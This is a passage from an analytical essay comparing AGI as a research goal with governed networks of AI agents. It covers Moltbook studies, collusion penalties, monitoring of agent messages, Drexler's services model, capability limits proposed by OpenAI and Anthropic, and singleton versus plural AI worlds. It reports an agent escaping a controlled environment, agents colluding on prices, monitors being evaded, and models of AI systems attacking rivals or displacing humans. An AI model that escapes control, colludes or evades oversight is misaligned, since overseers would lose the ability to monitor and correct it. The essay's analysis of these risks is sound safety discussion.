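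Han also asks computer scientists to work with psychologists, historians, artists and others. She expects AI models to keep making false statements even as the field progresses, so she wants permanent checks for them. Like Leibo and colleagues, she wants AI to adapt to its users. A chemist, for example, may need information about explosives that a system should not give to the general public. Someone then has to verify that the user is a chemist, and registered identities could make that easier.

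Most of this advice applies as much to a single assistant as to a network, but her call for research on interaction is more relevant to networks. She criticises safety tests that developers run once, after training, and wants repeated tests with different kinds of users and with several agents and people at the same time. In the Internet of Everything, a care robot would act on data from many other devices, and a fault in one of them could make the robot harm a patient. Han suggests managing shared data better but says little else about how to prevent this.

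### How far the measures have got

| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Fines, suspensions and a permanent log | Reduced signs of collusion in a simulated market |
| Written ban on collusion | Had no reliable effect in the same market |
| Safety lead in a team | Helped teams of Claude agents to catch sepsis cases |
| Testing for tasks that only the group can do | Tried on Moltbook, with a negative result |
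| Looking for clusters in the graph | Tried on Moltbook, which had dominant agents instead |
| Registration with a legal owner | Proposed; about 35% of the Moltbook agents with known profiles had verified accounts on X |
| Gated sandbox for a whole market | Proposed |
| Deposits that agents can lose | Proposed |
| Circuit breakers | In use on stock exchanges; proposed for markets of agents |
| Fee for redundant data | Proposed |
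| Government AI that audits other AI | Proposed |

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development, and they recommend starting with small, well-defined markets. Some other proposals are more elaborate but no better tested. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes that separate agents set the rules for a job, carry it out and judge the result, and that agents put down deposits they lose if they misbehave. Ruan demonstrates the design with a case study of a cross-border payment, worked through on paper. Ruan works for a foundation whose system would use its own digital token, so the paper is partly promotion.

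The Moltbook studies don't show whether their methods would detect an intelligence core, because the site apparently had none. Researchers could test this by building a team with known abilities, hiding it among thousands of ordinary agents and checking whether the methods detect it.

### Whether visible interactions make a network easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. An overseer can record, limit or block the messages between agents, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's internal reasoning. The simulated market supports this to some extent, since the program that penalised collusion monitored only what the firms produced. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), adds that regulators can inspect the rules and records without seeing any company's code if these are kept outside the agents.

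Dividing work among a thousand agents adds messages that people can read, but each agent is still as opaque inside as a single model of the same kind. A developer could also make a single AGI act only through gateways and log everything it did. The advantage of a network is that it exposes some of the intermediate steps, though a single model's written reasoning also exposes some.

People can also see messages without understanding them. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem sent 2.7 million messages. At one minute per message, a person working full time would need more than 20 years to read them. AI monitors could read them much faster, but people would then have to trust the monitors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that markets of AGI agents could behave in ways that no participant understands, as human financial markets can.

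Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents matched one another's public prices. An overseer who saw every price would still have had to decide whether the agents were colluding or responding to the same market.

Overseers also have to choose how much to reveal. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish their rules so that agents can work out how to comply, whereas Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring so that agents can't evade it. A market could publish its rules and hide the details of its monitoring, as tax authorities publish the law but not how they choose whom to audit.

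Somebody also has to run the directory, the gateways and the logs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of this central infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. If nobody runs it, each company sees only its own agents' exchanges. The claim that networks are easier to govern is therefore most convincing for a designed market with registered owners and easily measured harms, and much weaker for the vast, unplanned agent economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect if current trends continue.

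## The case for keeping AGI as the goal

Many AI researchers would keep AGI as the goal, partly because even a well-governed network needs someone to build capable agents. They also point to how AI has progressed so far, the benefits they expect from general systems, and the need for safety researchers to know what they are preparing for. Some would keep the goal but limit how far AI may exceed people.

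### General methods and human design

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computing power eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Progress later levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a much larger scale. In chess, many researchers had tried to write programs that understood the game as people do, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

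This supports the case for AGI only if specialised systems and carefully organised teams will be superseded, as hand-built knowledge was. A company might spend a year writing roles and rules for twelve agents, only to find that the next general model can do the whole job alone. On this view, work on better general models has more lasting value than work on specialised systems, which soon become obsolete.

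Recent results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for keeping AGI as the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all its unfamiliar environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, eight months later, the general model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

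This counts against any claim that the field was already stuck in March. But it can't show that the field is heading for the best outcome, because scores also rise on the way to a local optimum. The engineer with ten designs saw her scores rise from 2 to 4 to 7 before she stopped at the wrong design. ARC-AGI-3 also tests one system working alone, so it can't measure whether a different kind of AI would be better for the people who live with it.

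Human design still affects the score, too. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard software. Someone who accepts Sutton's lesson would expect later models to close that gap without adapted software. That may be happening, since the score with the standard software rose from 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September to about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

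The larger weakness is that Sutton's lesson concerns methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. The chess program of 1997 could only play chess. AlphaFold learned from data, as Sutton would recommend, but for the narrow task of predicting protein structures. Developers could also apply the lesson to networks by letting agents learn through trial and error how to divide their work.

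So the lesson gives us reason to doubt that hand-written roles will make groups more capable, which weakens the case for some of what Evans and colleagues propose. It matters less for rules meant for safety. For example, a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats can be worth requiring even if it doesn't make the agent better at its job.

### Whether capable members have to come first

Another argument is that a network is limited by the quality of its members, so the field should build AGI first and organise it into networks afterwards. *From AGI to ASI*, which first appeared in June 2026, gives the fullest account of that order. Its fourteen authors, all with ties to Google DeepMind, include Shane Legg. They treat collectives of AGI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, and Genewein, the lead author, kept this classification in his November essay.

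They place superintelligence far above AGI. They define an AGI as about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

Copying could cover much of that distance. Educating an expert takes decades, but a developer can copy a program in moments, along with everything it has learned. The number of copies the developer can run then depends on computing power. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. After ten more years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every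 one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

Copies may also be easier to organise than people. For example, an AGI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management. If all this is right, each improvement to one model benefits every copy in the group.

The quality of a group's members can greatly affect its chance of success. Suppose 10,000 agents work separately on a problem with a checkable answer, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If a better model raises each agent's chance to one in 10,000, the group's chance rises to about 63%. But a million copies of the weaker model would also have about a 63% chance. In this case, a laboratory can use either a better model or a larger group, and should choose whichever is cheaper. The better model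 is essential only if the weaker one has no chance of solving the problem, because then no number of copies would help.

Supporters of networks can accept that members must be capable without accepting that each must be an AGI. None of the four agents that wrote the financial report in Tomašev and colleagues' paper could do the full range of human mental work. Bratton and colleagues think AGI itself may arrive through a society of such agents. *From AGI to ASI* doesn't rule this out, and even allows that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Two of its authors, Matija Franklin and Joel Leibo, have also co-written proposals for networks.

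The way today's groups of models work gives some support for developing capable members first. *From AGI to ASI* observes that their gains often come from doing many things at once, and that their specialisation tends to be superficial, such as different instructions for the same general model. It leaves open whether a group of similar models can become much more capable than its members.

The paper also describes how this could change. Specialisation saves effort, which the group uses to add members and specialise further, and the process repeats. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. A group of AI specialists might begin to improve this way before any member was an AGI, but it is unclear how large the effect would be.

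People who favour AGI also have a reply to the complaint that their goal neglects teamwork. *From AGI to ASI* bases its idea of general intelligence on a measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which can be written as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, and *V* is how well the system does at it. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A 10-bit task has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 12-bit task 1/4,096. The sum covers every task a computer could simulate, including tasks that require cooperation, so a system that worked badly with others would score lower.

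This reply works in theory, but in practice nobody can calculate the score, and laboratories use ordinary benchmarks instead. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably take more than high scores on a vast number of mostly static tasks. A general system would be good at teamwork only if its developers trained and tested it for that.

Even if AGI comes first, it need not be the final goal. In the scheme Genewein and his colleagues describe, AGI is an early stage. A laboratory that accepted their account could reasonably aim at AGI for now and at well-organised groups later, or start on both at once because developing such groups will also take time.

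### Whether services turn into agents

Drexler's AI services would each have a bounded task, but together they would provide general ability without a general agent. His critics say this arrangement wouldn't last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen compares tools, which give people advice, with agents, which act on their own. He argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are better at both acting and learning.

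When acting, an agent's advantage over a tool is mostly speed. If a job takes 1,000 steps and a person spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals alone take more than 33 hours. An agent also has an advantage in learning because it can choose which experiment to run, which data to collect and which calculation to spend more time on, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. If customers and companies reward better results, they will keep giving their tools more freedom until the tools are agents.

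Much of this has proved right. The best AI systems of 2026 work as agents, often for many hours, and people buy them because they don't need approval for every step. This supports the claim that autonomy is commercially valuable, but it doesn't show how general each agent has to be.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that even a fairly specific job requires general intelligence. A robot waiter or nursing home attendant would constantly meet situations nobody had foreseen, and no instruction could rule out every harmful way of carrying it out. The robot would therefore need autonomy, creativity, imagination and lifelong learning, among other qualities. Minai thinks a robot that lacked any of these would be "worse than useless".

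That claim is too strong for the waiter, because some restaurants already use robots that only carry plates and leave everything else to human staff. The argument holds up better for the nursing attendant, because a patient may need help before the robot can find a person to ask.

Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), also met criticism on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. A chief executive's job is a useful test of whether bounded services could compete with general agents. A pricing service might recommend cheaper products, a staffing service more hiring, and a finance service saving cash. Each could be right about its own task, but someone has to choose between them. An AI system that chose well would need wide knowledge and a long-term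 view of the company, and would start to resemble the general agent Drexler hoped to do without.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler answers that the AI services he proposes can include agents, provided that their tasks are bounded. He also argues that any technology that could produce an AGI agent could produce better services too, so the agent would have no special advantage. His model even allows a system to be trained from start to finish by reinforcement learning, because the reward can be for a limited task.

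This answer is more convincing for the chief executive than it first appears. Requiring human approval seriously slows a job with a thousand small steps, but a company may make only ten major strategic decisions a year. If AI services prepared the options and people spent two days on each decision, the company would lose little time. To gain much of an advantage, a rival that left strategy entirely to an AI system would have to make better decisions, not just faster ones. It might do so if AI became much better than people at strategy, but Drexler's customers would then be under pressure to approve whatever the AI system recommended.

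Developments since 2019 partly support both sides. One general model can now translate a letter, fix a program and sort invoices, so companies haven't built an entirely separate system for each task. But people mostly use that model for limited jobs that they set themselves, which is close to how Drexler expected services to work.

Gwern's argument is also a forecast, so it doesn't by itself show that AGI is a good goal. A laboratory might add that if someone will build general agents anyway, careful developers should do it first. That would be a good reason only if laboratories can't agree to hold back, and some of their leaders now say the laboratories should agree on limits.

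### The benefits of generality

Google (2025) describes AGI as a possible "catalyst for progress in many areas of life" in its announcement of a paper on AGI safety. An accompanying Google DeepMind post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, gives examples such as faster and more accurate medical diagnosis, personalised education, and tools that would let small organisations tackle problems once reserved for large institutions. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects people to do far more with AI than they could with steam engines or electricity, though he adds that this is not guaranteed.

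These are hopes expressed by companies that sell AI, and the examples don't clearly require AGI. Separate programs could diagnose patients and teach children. Justifying AGI by its benefits requires showing why generality itself is valuable.

One good reason to keep AGI as the goal is that the world contains a huge number of small tasks. Suppose 100,000 different tasks are each worth $50,000 a year to the people who need them, or $5 billion a year in total. If a specialised system costs $1 million to develop, nobody will build one for any of these tasks unless they are willing to wait twenty years to recover the money. A general system could do them all without a separate project for each. People with unusual needs would probably gain the most, such as patients with a disease too rare to justify its own software.

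Drexler could answer that AI will also make specialised systems much cheaper to develop. If a development service could build one for $1,000, all 100,000 tasks would be worth automating. The benefits case for AGI therefore depends on whether using one general system will be cheaper than producing specialists on demand. It may be, but nobody knows the costs yet, and the service that builds specialists would itself have to be very general.

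Some of the benefits may arrive even if models stop improving. *From AGI to ASI* calls this cognitive industrialisation. It estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem cost $4 million, a similar run would cost about $4 ten years from now. The paper stresses that such trends could slow, but if they continue, ordinary people could afford much of what only a leading laboratory can do now.

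This makes it harder to credit AGI with every benefit of future AI. The remaining benefits come from things that no current system can do at any price, such as finding cures that researchers can't find with today's models. These could be the most important benefits, but they are also the hardest to estimate.

The two sides disagree less about who should benefit. OpenAI says its mission is to spread the benefits of AGI as widely as possible, and that power should not be concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. Michael Jordan could agree with that, but he would probably ask why AI researchers who want many people to benefit measure their progress by what one machine can do.

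### A threshold for safety work

Safety researchers can't prepare for every possible AI system at once, so Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on one level of ability. That level is "Exceptional AGI", the 99th percentile on the scale by Morris and colleagues. The plan covers systems that act as agents, learn new concepts and partly improve themselves, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later.

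The plan relies on four assumptions:

- Nothing fundamental stops AI at the human level.
- Powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
- General ability won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort increase gradually.

Because there may be little time, Shah and colleagues mostly choose safety measures that fit current training methods, even where other approaches might eventually offer firmer guarantees. They also assume that AI capabilities will grow gradually, which would allow them to test these measures on one generation of models and correct mistakes before the next.

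The same assumption makes the threshold for AGI less clear, because if ability grows gradually, a system at the 99th percentile isn't very different from one at the 98th. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point to Google DeepMind staff in July. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) accepts that very powerful AI is possible but doubts that AGI is well defined, and sees a continuum instead of a discrete point. *From AGI to ASI* also describes a continuum, and suggests that society may face a series of large changes rather than a single one when AGI arrives.

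A line on a continuum can still be useful. The law needs an age of adulthood, even though nobody matures overnight at eighteen. But such a line requires something we can measure, and general ability is harder to measure than age. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder for the abilities that matter most to automating AI research, which are among the ones safety researchers most need to track.

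To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would test a model for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and decide in advance which scores call for extra protection. A model could reach one of these thresholds before AGI, while it was still very bad at many ordinary tasks, so the tests would work just as well if the field stopped talking about AGI. The researchers use the level of AGI mainly to decide which kinds of system their plan has to cover.

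The claim that someone must align individual systems in any case is more convincing. Shah and colleagues propose two defences against a model that works against its developer's intentions. The first is to train it not to, with AI systems helping people judge its work. The second is to restrict what it can access and monitor what it does, as one would with an employee who might be untrustworthy. A network needs both defences, because its agents run on models that someone has to train, and a single untrustworthy agent with access to a bank's systems could do great damage.

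If Minai is right, even good training will have limits. He thinks the qualities that make an agent useful also make it able to deceive and disobey, so the best developers can achieve is "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. That may not be enough in a large network. If a million agents each take 100 actions a day and 99.99% of the actions are acceptable, the network still produces 10,000 unacceptable actions every day. Better training would reduce that number, and other safeguards would have to catch the rest.

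Some risks arise from interactions in which no single system is at fault. Shah and colleagues leave these "structural risks" out of their plan because a developer often can't address them without new norms or institutions. They add that methods for aligning one model would still help, because a regulator could then require models to follow a chosen standard.

This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it may leave too much for others to do. A developer can fix some group failures without waiting for new institutions. For example, making one coder the safety lead helped Claude teams catch sepsis cases, and required only a change to the team's instructions. Some outside experts also had broader doubts about the plan. One was Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, although he told Fortune (2025) that the plan was an "admirable effort".

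### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

Someone can want AGI without wanting AI to become as capable as possible. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

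Their reason goes beyond the usual worry about misaligned AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, the danger depends on how far AI exceeds human understanding, and a laboratory could reduce it by waiting as well as by improving its models' aims.

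OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the limits a little earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so laboratories would limit ability by agreeing not to go below a certain perplexity.

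The measure is attractive because it gives one number and doesn't depend on anyone's list of human abilities. Laboratories already track it during training, and it helps them predict how strong a model will be after the first stage. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He thinks perplexity is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. A laboratory that had reached the limit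 would therefore have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

A perplexity limit also doesn't cover groups of models. A laboratory could keep its model at the agreed perplexity and run a hundred times as many copies, which in the earlier calculation raised the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 63%. It could also train the copies to coordinate better. Of the four routes to superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, the limit would mainly block larger models and more data, and it could make the route through collectives more attractive. A limit meant to keep AI within human control would need to cover the abilities of a laboratory's largest group of agents as well as those of a single model.

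Altman and Brockman also leave the first limit undecided, except that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say who would check that laboratories keep to the limits, or what would happen to one that didn't. These gaps matter because a laboratory that holds back can fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a controlled environment, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A laboratory that expected its rivals to ignore the limits would have little reason to pause again.

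## Whether many AI systems are safer than one

With only one advanced AI system, or one authority over all such systems, no laboratory would have to worry about falling behind a rival. But nothing could stop that system or authority if it went wrong, so some people would prefer many systems. The dispute is about power and survival, and many systems could be safer even if a single one would be more capable.

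### A world with one authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a democracy does.

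Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent an arms race, for example, or stop one state from using a decisive new technology to harm everyone else. It could also stop competition from slowly favouring ways of life that nobody wants.

His main argument against a singleton is that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When one country adopts a disastrous economic system, other countries can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better-run countries. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and with good enough surveillance the singleton might last forever. An attempt to create one by force could also start a war.

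Bostrom still thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points out that human societies have grown from small bands to states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence, since it could stop at three or four large blocs.

### The case for a plural world

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) uses "singleton" more narrowly, for one ultra-powerful AI whose builders are both the most trustworthy people and the first to succeed. He prefers a plural world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects accidents and misuse in that world, as happened with the printing press and the internet, but thinks that nearly all technologies have improved life overall. Some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from giving one person, government or group too much power. Naam concludes that anyone who wants a singleton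 needs extremely strong evidence, and that the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments.

History supports his worry about tyranny, but it is less useful for judging the dangers of widespread AI, because no one would be left to study a technology that had wiped out humanity. Rod Deyo, who commented on Naam's essay, agreed that many models are more likely than one, but asked readers to imagine the same diversity in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

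In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the most trustworthy people should build one system for everyone. He thinks any person, company or nation can become grandiose and self-protective under the wrong kind of pressure. If he is right, finding trustworthy people isn't enough, because winning the race might change them.

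Evans and colleagues appeal to the reasoning behind the American constitution. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, and that "power must check power".

Such checks work among people partly because nobody is strong enough to rule alone. A president needs soldiers, judges and tax collectors, and any of them can refuse an order. Someone with a million obedient agents would need far fewer people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, adds that negotiation depends on a balance of power. Human groups have usually fared badly when another group became much stronger. Several superintelligent systems might therefore keep one another in check and still ignore people. Having many systems protects people only if they control some of them or have something to offer them.

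### Systems and owners

Naam's choice between one AI and many combines two separate questions: how many separately built systems there are, and how many people or organisations control them.

| Arrangement | Separately built systems | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million agents on its own model | One | One |
| Several governments jointly control one AGI | One | Several |
| One government controls AGIs from different laboratories | Several | One |
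| Rival companies each have their own AGI | Several | Several |

Having several owners helps guard against tyranny. If several governments control one AGI, each can object when another tries to misuse it, but all of them will suffer if it has a hidden flaw. Having several separately built systems helps guard against such flaws, but does much less to restrain a single owner, who can use all of them for the same purpose.

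A few rival companies are also far from the plural world that Naam wants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the present situation as a handful of companies racing for customers and investors, and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He doesn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. The public faces the dangers of a race while very few companies hold the power.

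### When one failure is enough

Suppose the world has 100 AI systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing badly. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance that all fail is 0.01^100, which is practically zero. With only one system, both chances would be 1%.

Which world is safer therefore depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Chance with 100 independent systems | Chance with one system |
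|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | Cannot happen |
| 3 | 7.9% | Cannot happen |
| 5 | 0.3% | Cannot happen |
| All of them | Practically zero | 1% |

The middle rows are slightly biased against the plural world, because a singleton is so powerful that its one failure could do as much damage as several failures among the 100 systems. If the singleton's failure always causes a catastrophe, its risk is 1% in every row, and the 100 systems are safer only if the world can survive at least four failures.

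A single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe if an AI system helped someone release an engineered virus. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe if capable AI virologists and hackers become widespread. Naam would answer that widespread AI also strengthens the defence. That is convincing for a software flaw that someone can repair within hours, but much less so for a virus that spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. If one failure is enough, each of the hundred systems would have to be about a hundred times less likely to fail than the single system for the two worlds to be equally safe.

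The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a much worse case, in which each new superintelligence has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single superintelligence would probably not share them, but among a hundred, about ten would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with the hundred, because the ten could speak for humanity and because even weak parties can gain influence in a coalition, as small states do.

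But ten friendly systems might not be able to protect people from the other ninety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems only tentatively. They accept that long wars between AI systems could kill people who have no part in them, and that if wars were frequent enough, gambling on a single system could be the better choice.

### How rival systems fail

The figure of 63% also depends on the systems failing independently, which copies of one model are unlikely to do. In the extreme case, the copies all fail together or not at all, so the chance that they all fail is 1% however many there are, and many copies are no safer than one.

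The failures of separately built systems are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a hundred systems share a flaw that makes them all fail, and each system also has a 0.5% chance of failing for its own reasons. A single system would then have about a 1% chance of failing. With a hundred, the chance that they all fail is about 0.5%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 40%. If their failures were fully independent, the chance that they all fail would be close to zero.

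Rival companies' models seem to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were known. Each pair of models' errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The models learned from much of the same internet data, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge. But the errors of any sensible forecasters would be somewhat correlated, because a surprising event makes all of them wrong in the same direction.

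Multiple-choice questions partly avoid this problem, because two models can choose different wrong answers. On one set of questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If it continues, having many developers will provide less protection as AI improves.

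These studies tested older models on questions of fact, and two systems could share many false beliefs but have quite different flaws in their aims. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that rival systems are independent. Shared failures are also hard to notice because, as Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out, a mistake that every agent makes looks like agreement.

### Whether a plural world would last

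Even a world that starts with several advanced systems might end with one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AGIs that both want power. The first prepares an attack on the second, which prepares a defence. The first wins if

*A* < *L* + *D*

where *A* is the time it needs for the attack, *D* is the time the second needs for its defence, and *L* is how far the second lags behind. Suppose the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 10. A rival that lags by 15 days is ready on day 25 and survives. A rival that lags by 60 days loses before it has begun to prepare.

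In one of their examples, the lag is months, while attack and defence take days. With their illustrative probabilities, the chance that only one system survives is at least 92%. The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two can't reach an agreement, so it doesn't show that such a war is likely. It does suggest that a world with many AI systems is more stable when the leading ones are similarly capable. Unfortunately, it is also hard for anyone in a close race to slow down without falling behind.

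Paquette (2020) argues in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* that a singleton created by one AI's sudden rise shouldn't be a serious concern, because knowledge is social. A word means something only because people agree on its meaning, so a machine can't learn a language by reading alone and needs someone to teach it first. Paquette thought the teaching would take at least a year, and reading every book at least another. He expected people to teach a group of agents, which would then teach the next group, so there would never be just one.

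The claim about reading is less plausible now that language models have learned to translate, write programs and solve research problems mostly from huge amounts of text. Paquette could answer that the text came from people talking to one another, and that people also correct the models afterwards. But this would defend the social origin of knowledge, not the slow teaching his argument depends on.

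His own figures don't rule out a singleton either. A system that took two years to learn what humanity knows could still end up far ahead of its rivals. The several agents he expects might all be copies with the same owner. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could also form slowly, through political union.

Paquette also argues that a system with more knowledge than everyone else would have to share it or live in a reality that nobody else understood. But secret knowledge can be very useful. An army that has broken its enemy's code gains most by telling nobody. Paquette is right that an AI system may depend on others for a long time, for instance to run experiments or to get a company's private records. That could delay a singleton, but the system might also buy or steal what it needed.

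He also suggests that peers can deal with a dangerous agent, as the body's cells and the legal system deal with harmful members. This repeats the argument for a plural world and has the same weakness. If most of the peers are AI systems, their idea of abnormal behaviour may not match people's.

### Competition that nobody can leave

In a world with many AI systems, competition may be impossible to stop, a problem a singleton would avoid because it has no equals. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) uses stories to show how this competition could lead to human extinction without any single person or AI system being the cause.

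In one story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that the companies have done harm. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

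Critch retells the story with engineers losing control before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person can wander off without changing where the group is going. The pressure to produce leads to the same outcome, so correcting one company's AI wouldn't be enough. Critch would both align each system and find ways to make competition less intense.

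The pressure doesn't have to be extreme. Suppose two groups of companies start equally large. One waits for human approval and grows by 5% a year, while the other doesn't wait and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the group that waits makes up 28% of their combined size, and after 50 years only 9%, even though it has grown more than elevenfold.

AI laboratories already face this kind of pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI models. According to Goertzel, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, but the White House pushed back and Beijing denounced the idea as fearmongering. So competitors can recognise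 the problem and still struggle to get everyone to agree.

A reviewer of Critch's essay objects that he assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can survive for a long time without making the most efficient choice, and customers may turn against those that do. It is also unclear why the companies' own AI systems would go along with this. Shareholders need water and oxygen too, and a system that served them well would warn them and seek an agreement with its rivals. Critch's story is most plausible if the systems are somewhat misaligned, or if such agreements are very hard to reach.

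Military competition leaves less time to reach an agreement. Critch imagines two countries that deter each other with AI systems for detecting attacks. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another people make the final decision but have orders to retaliate. The outcome is the same in both, so leaving the final decision to people helps only if they are free to doubt the warning.

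*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that each country insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons. Each side has a strong interest in the other being able to recognise a false alarm.

### Slow loss of human influence

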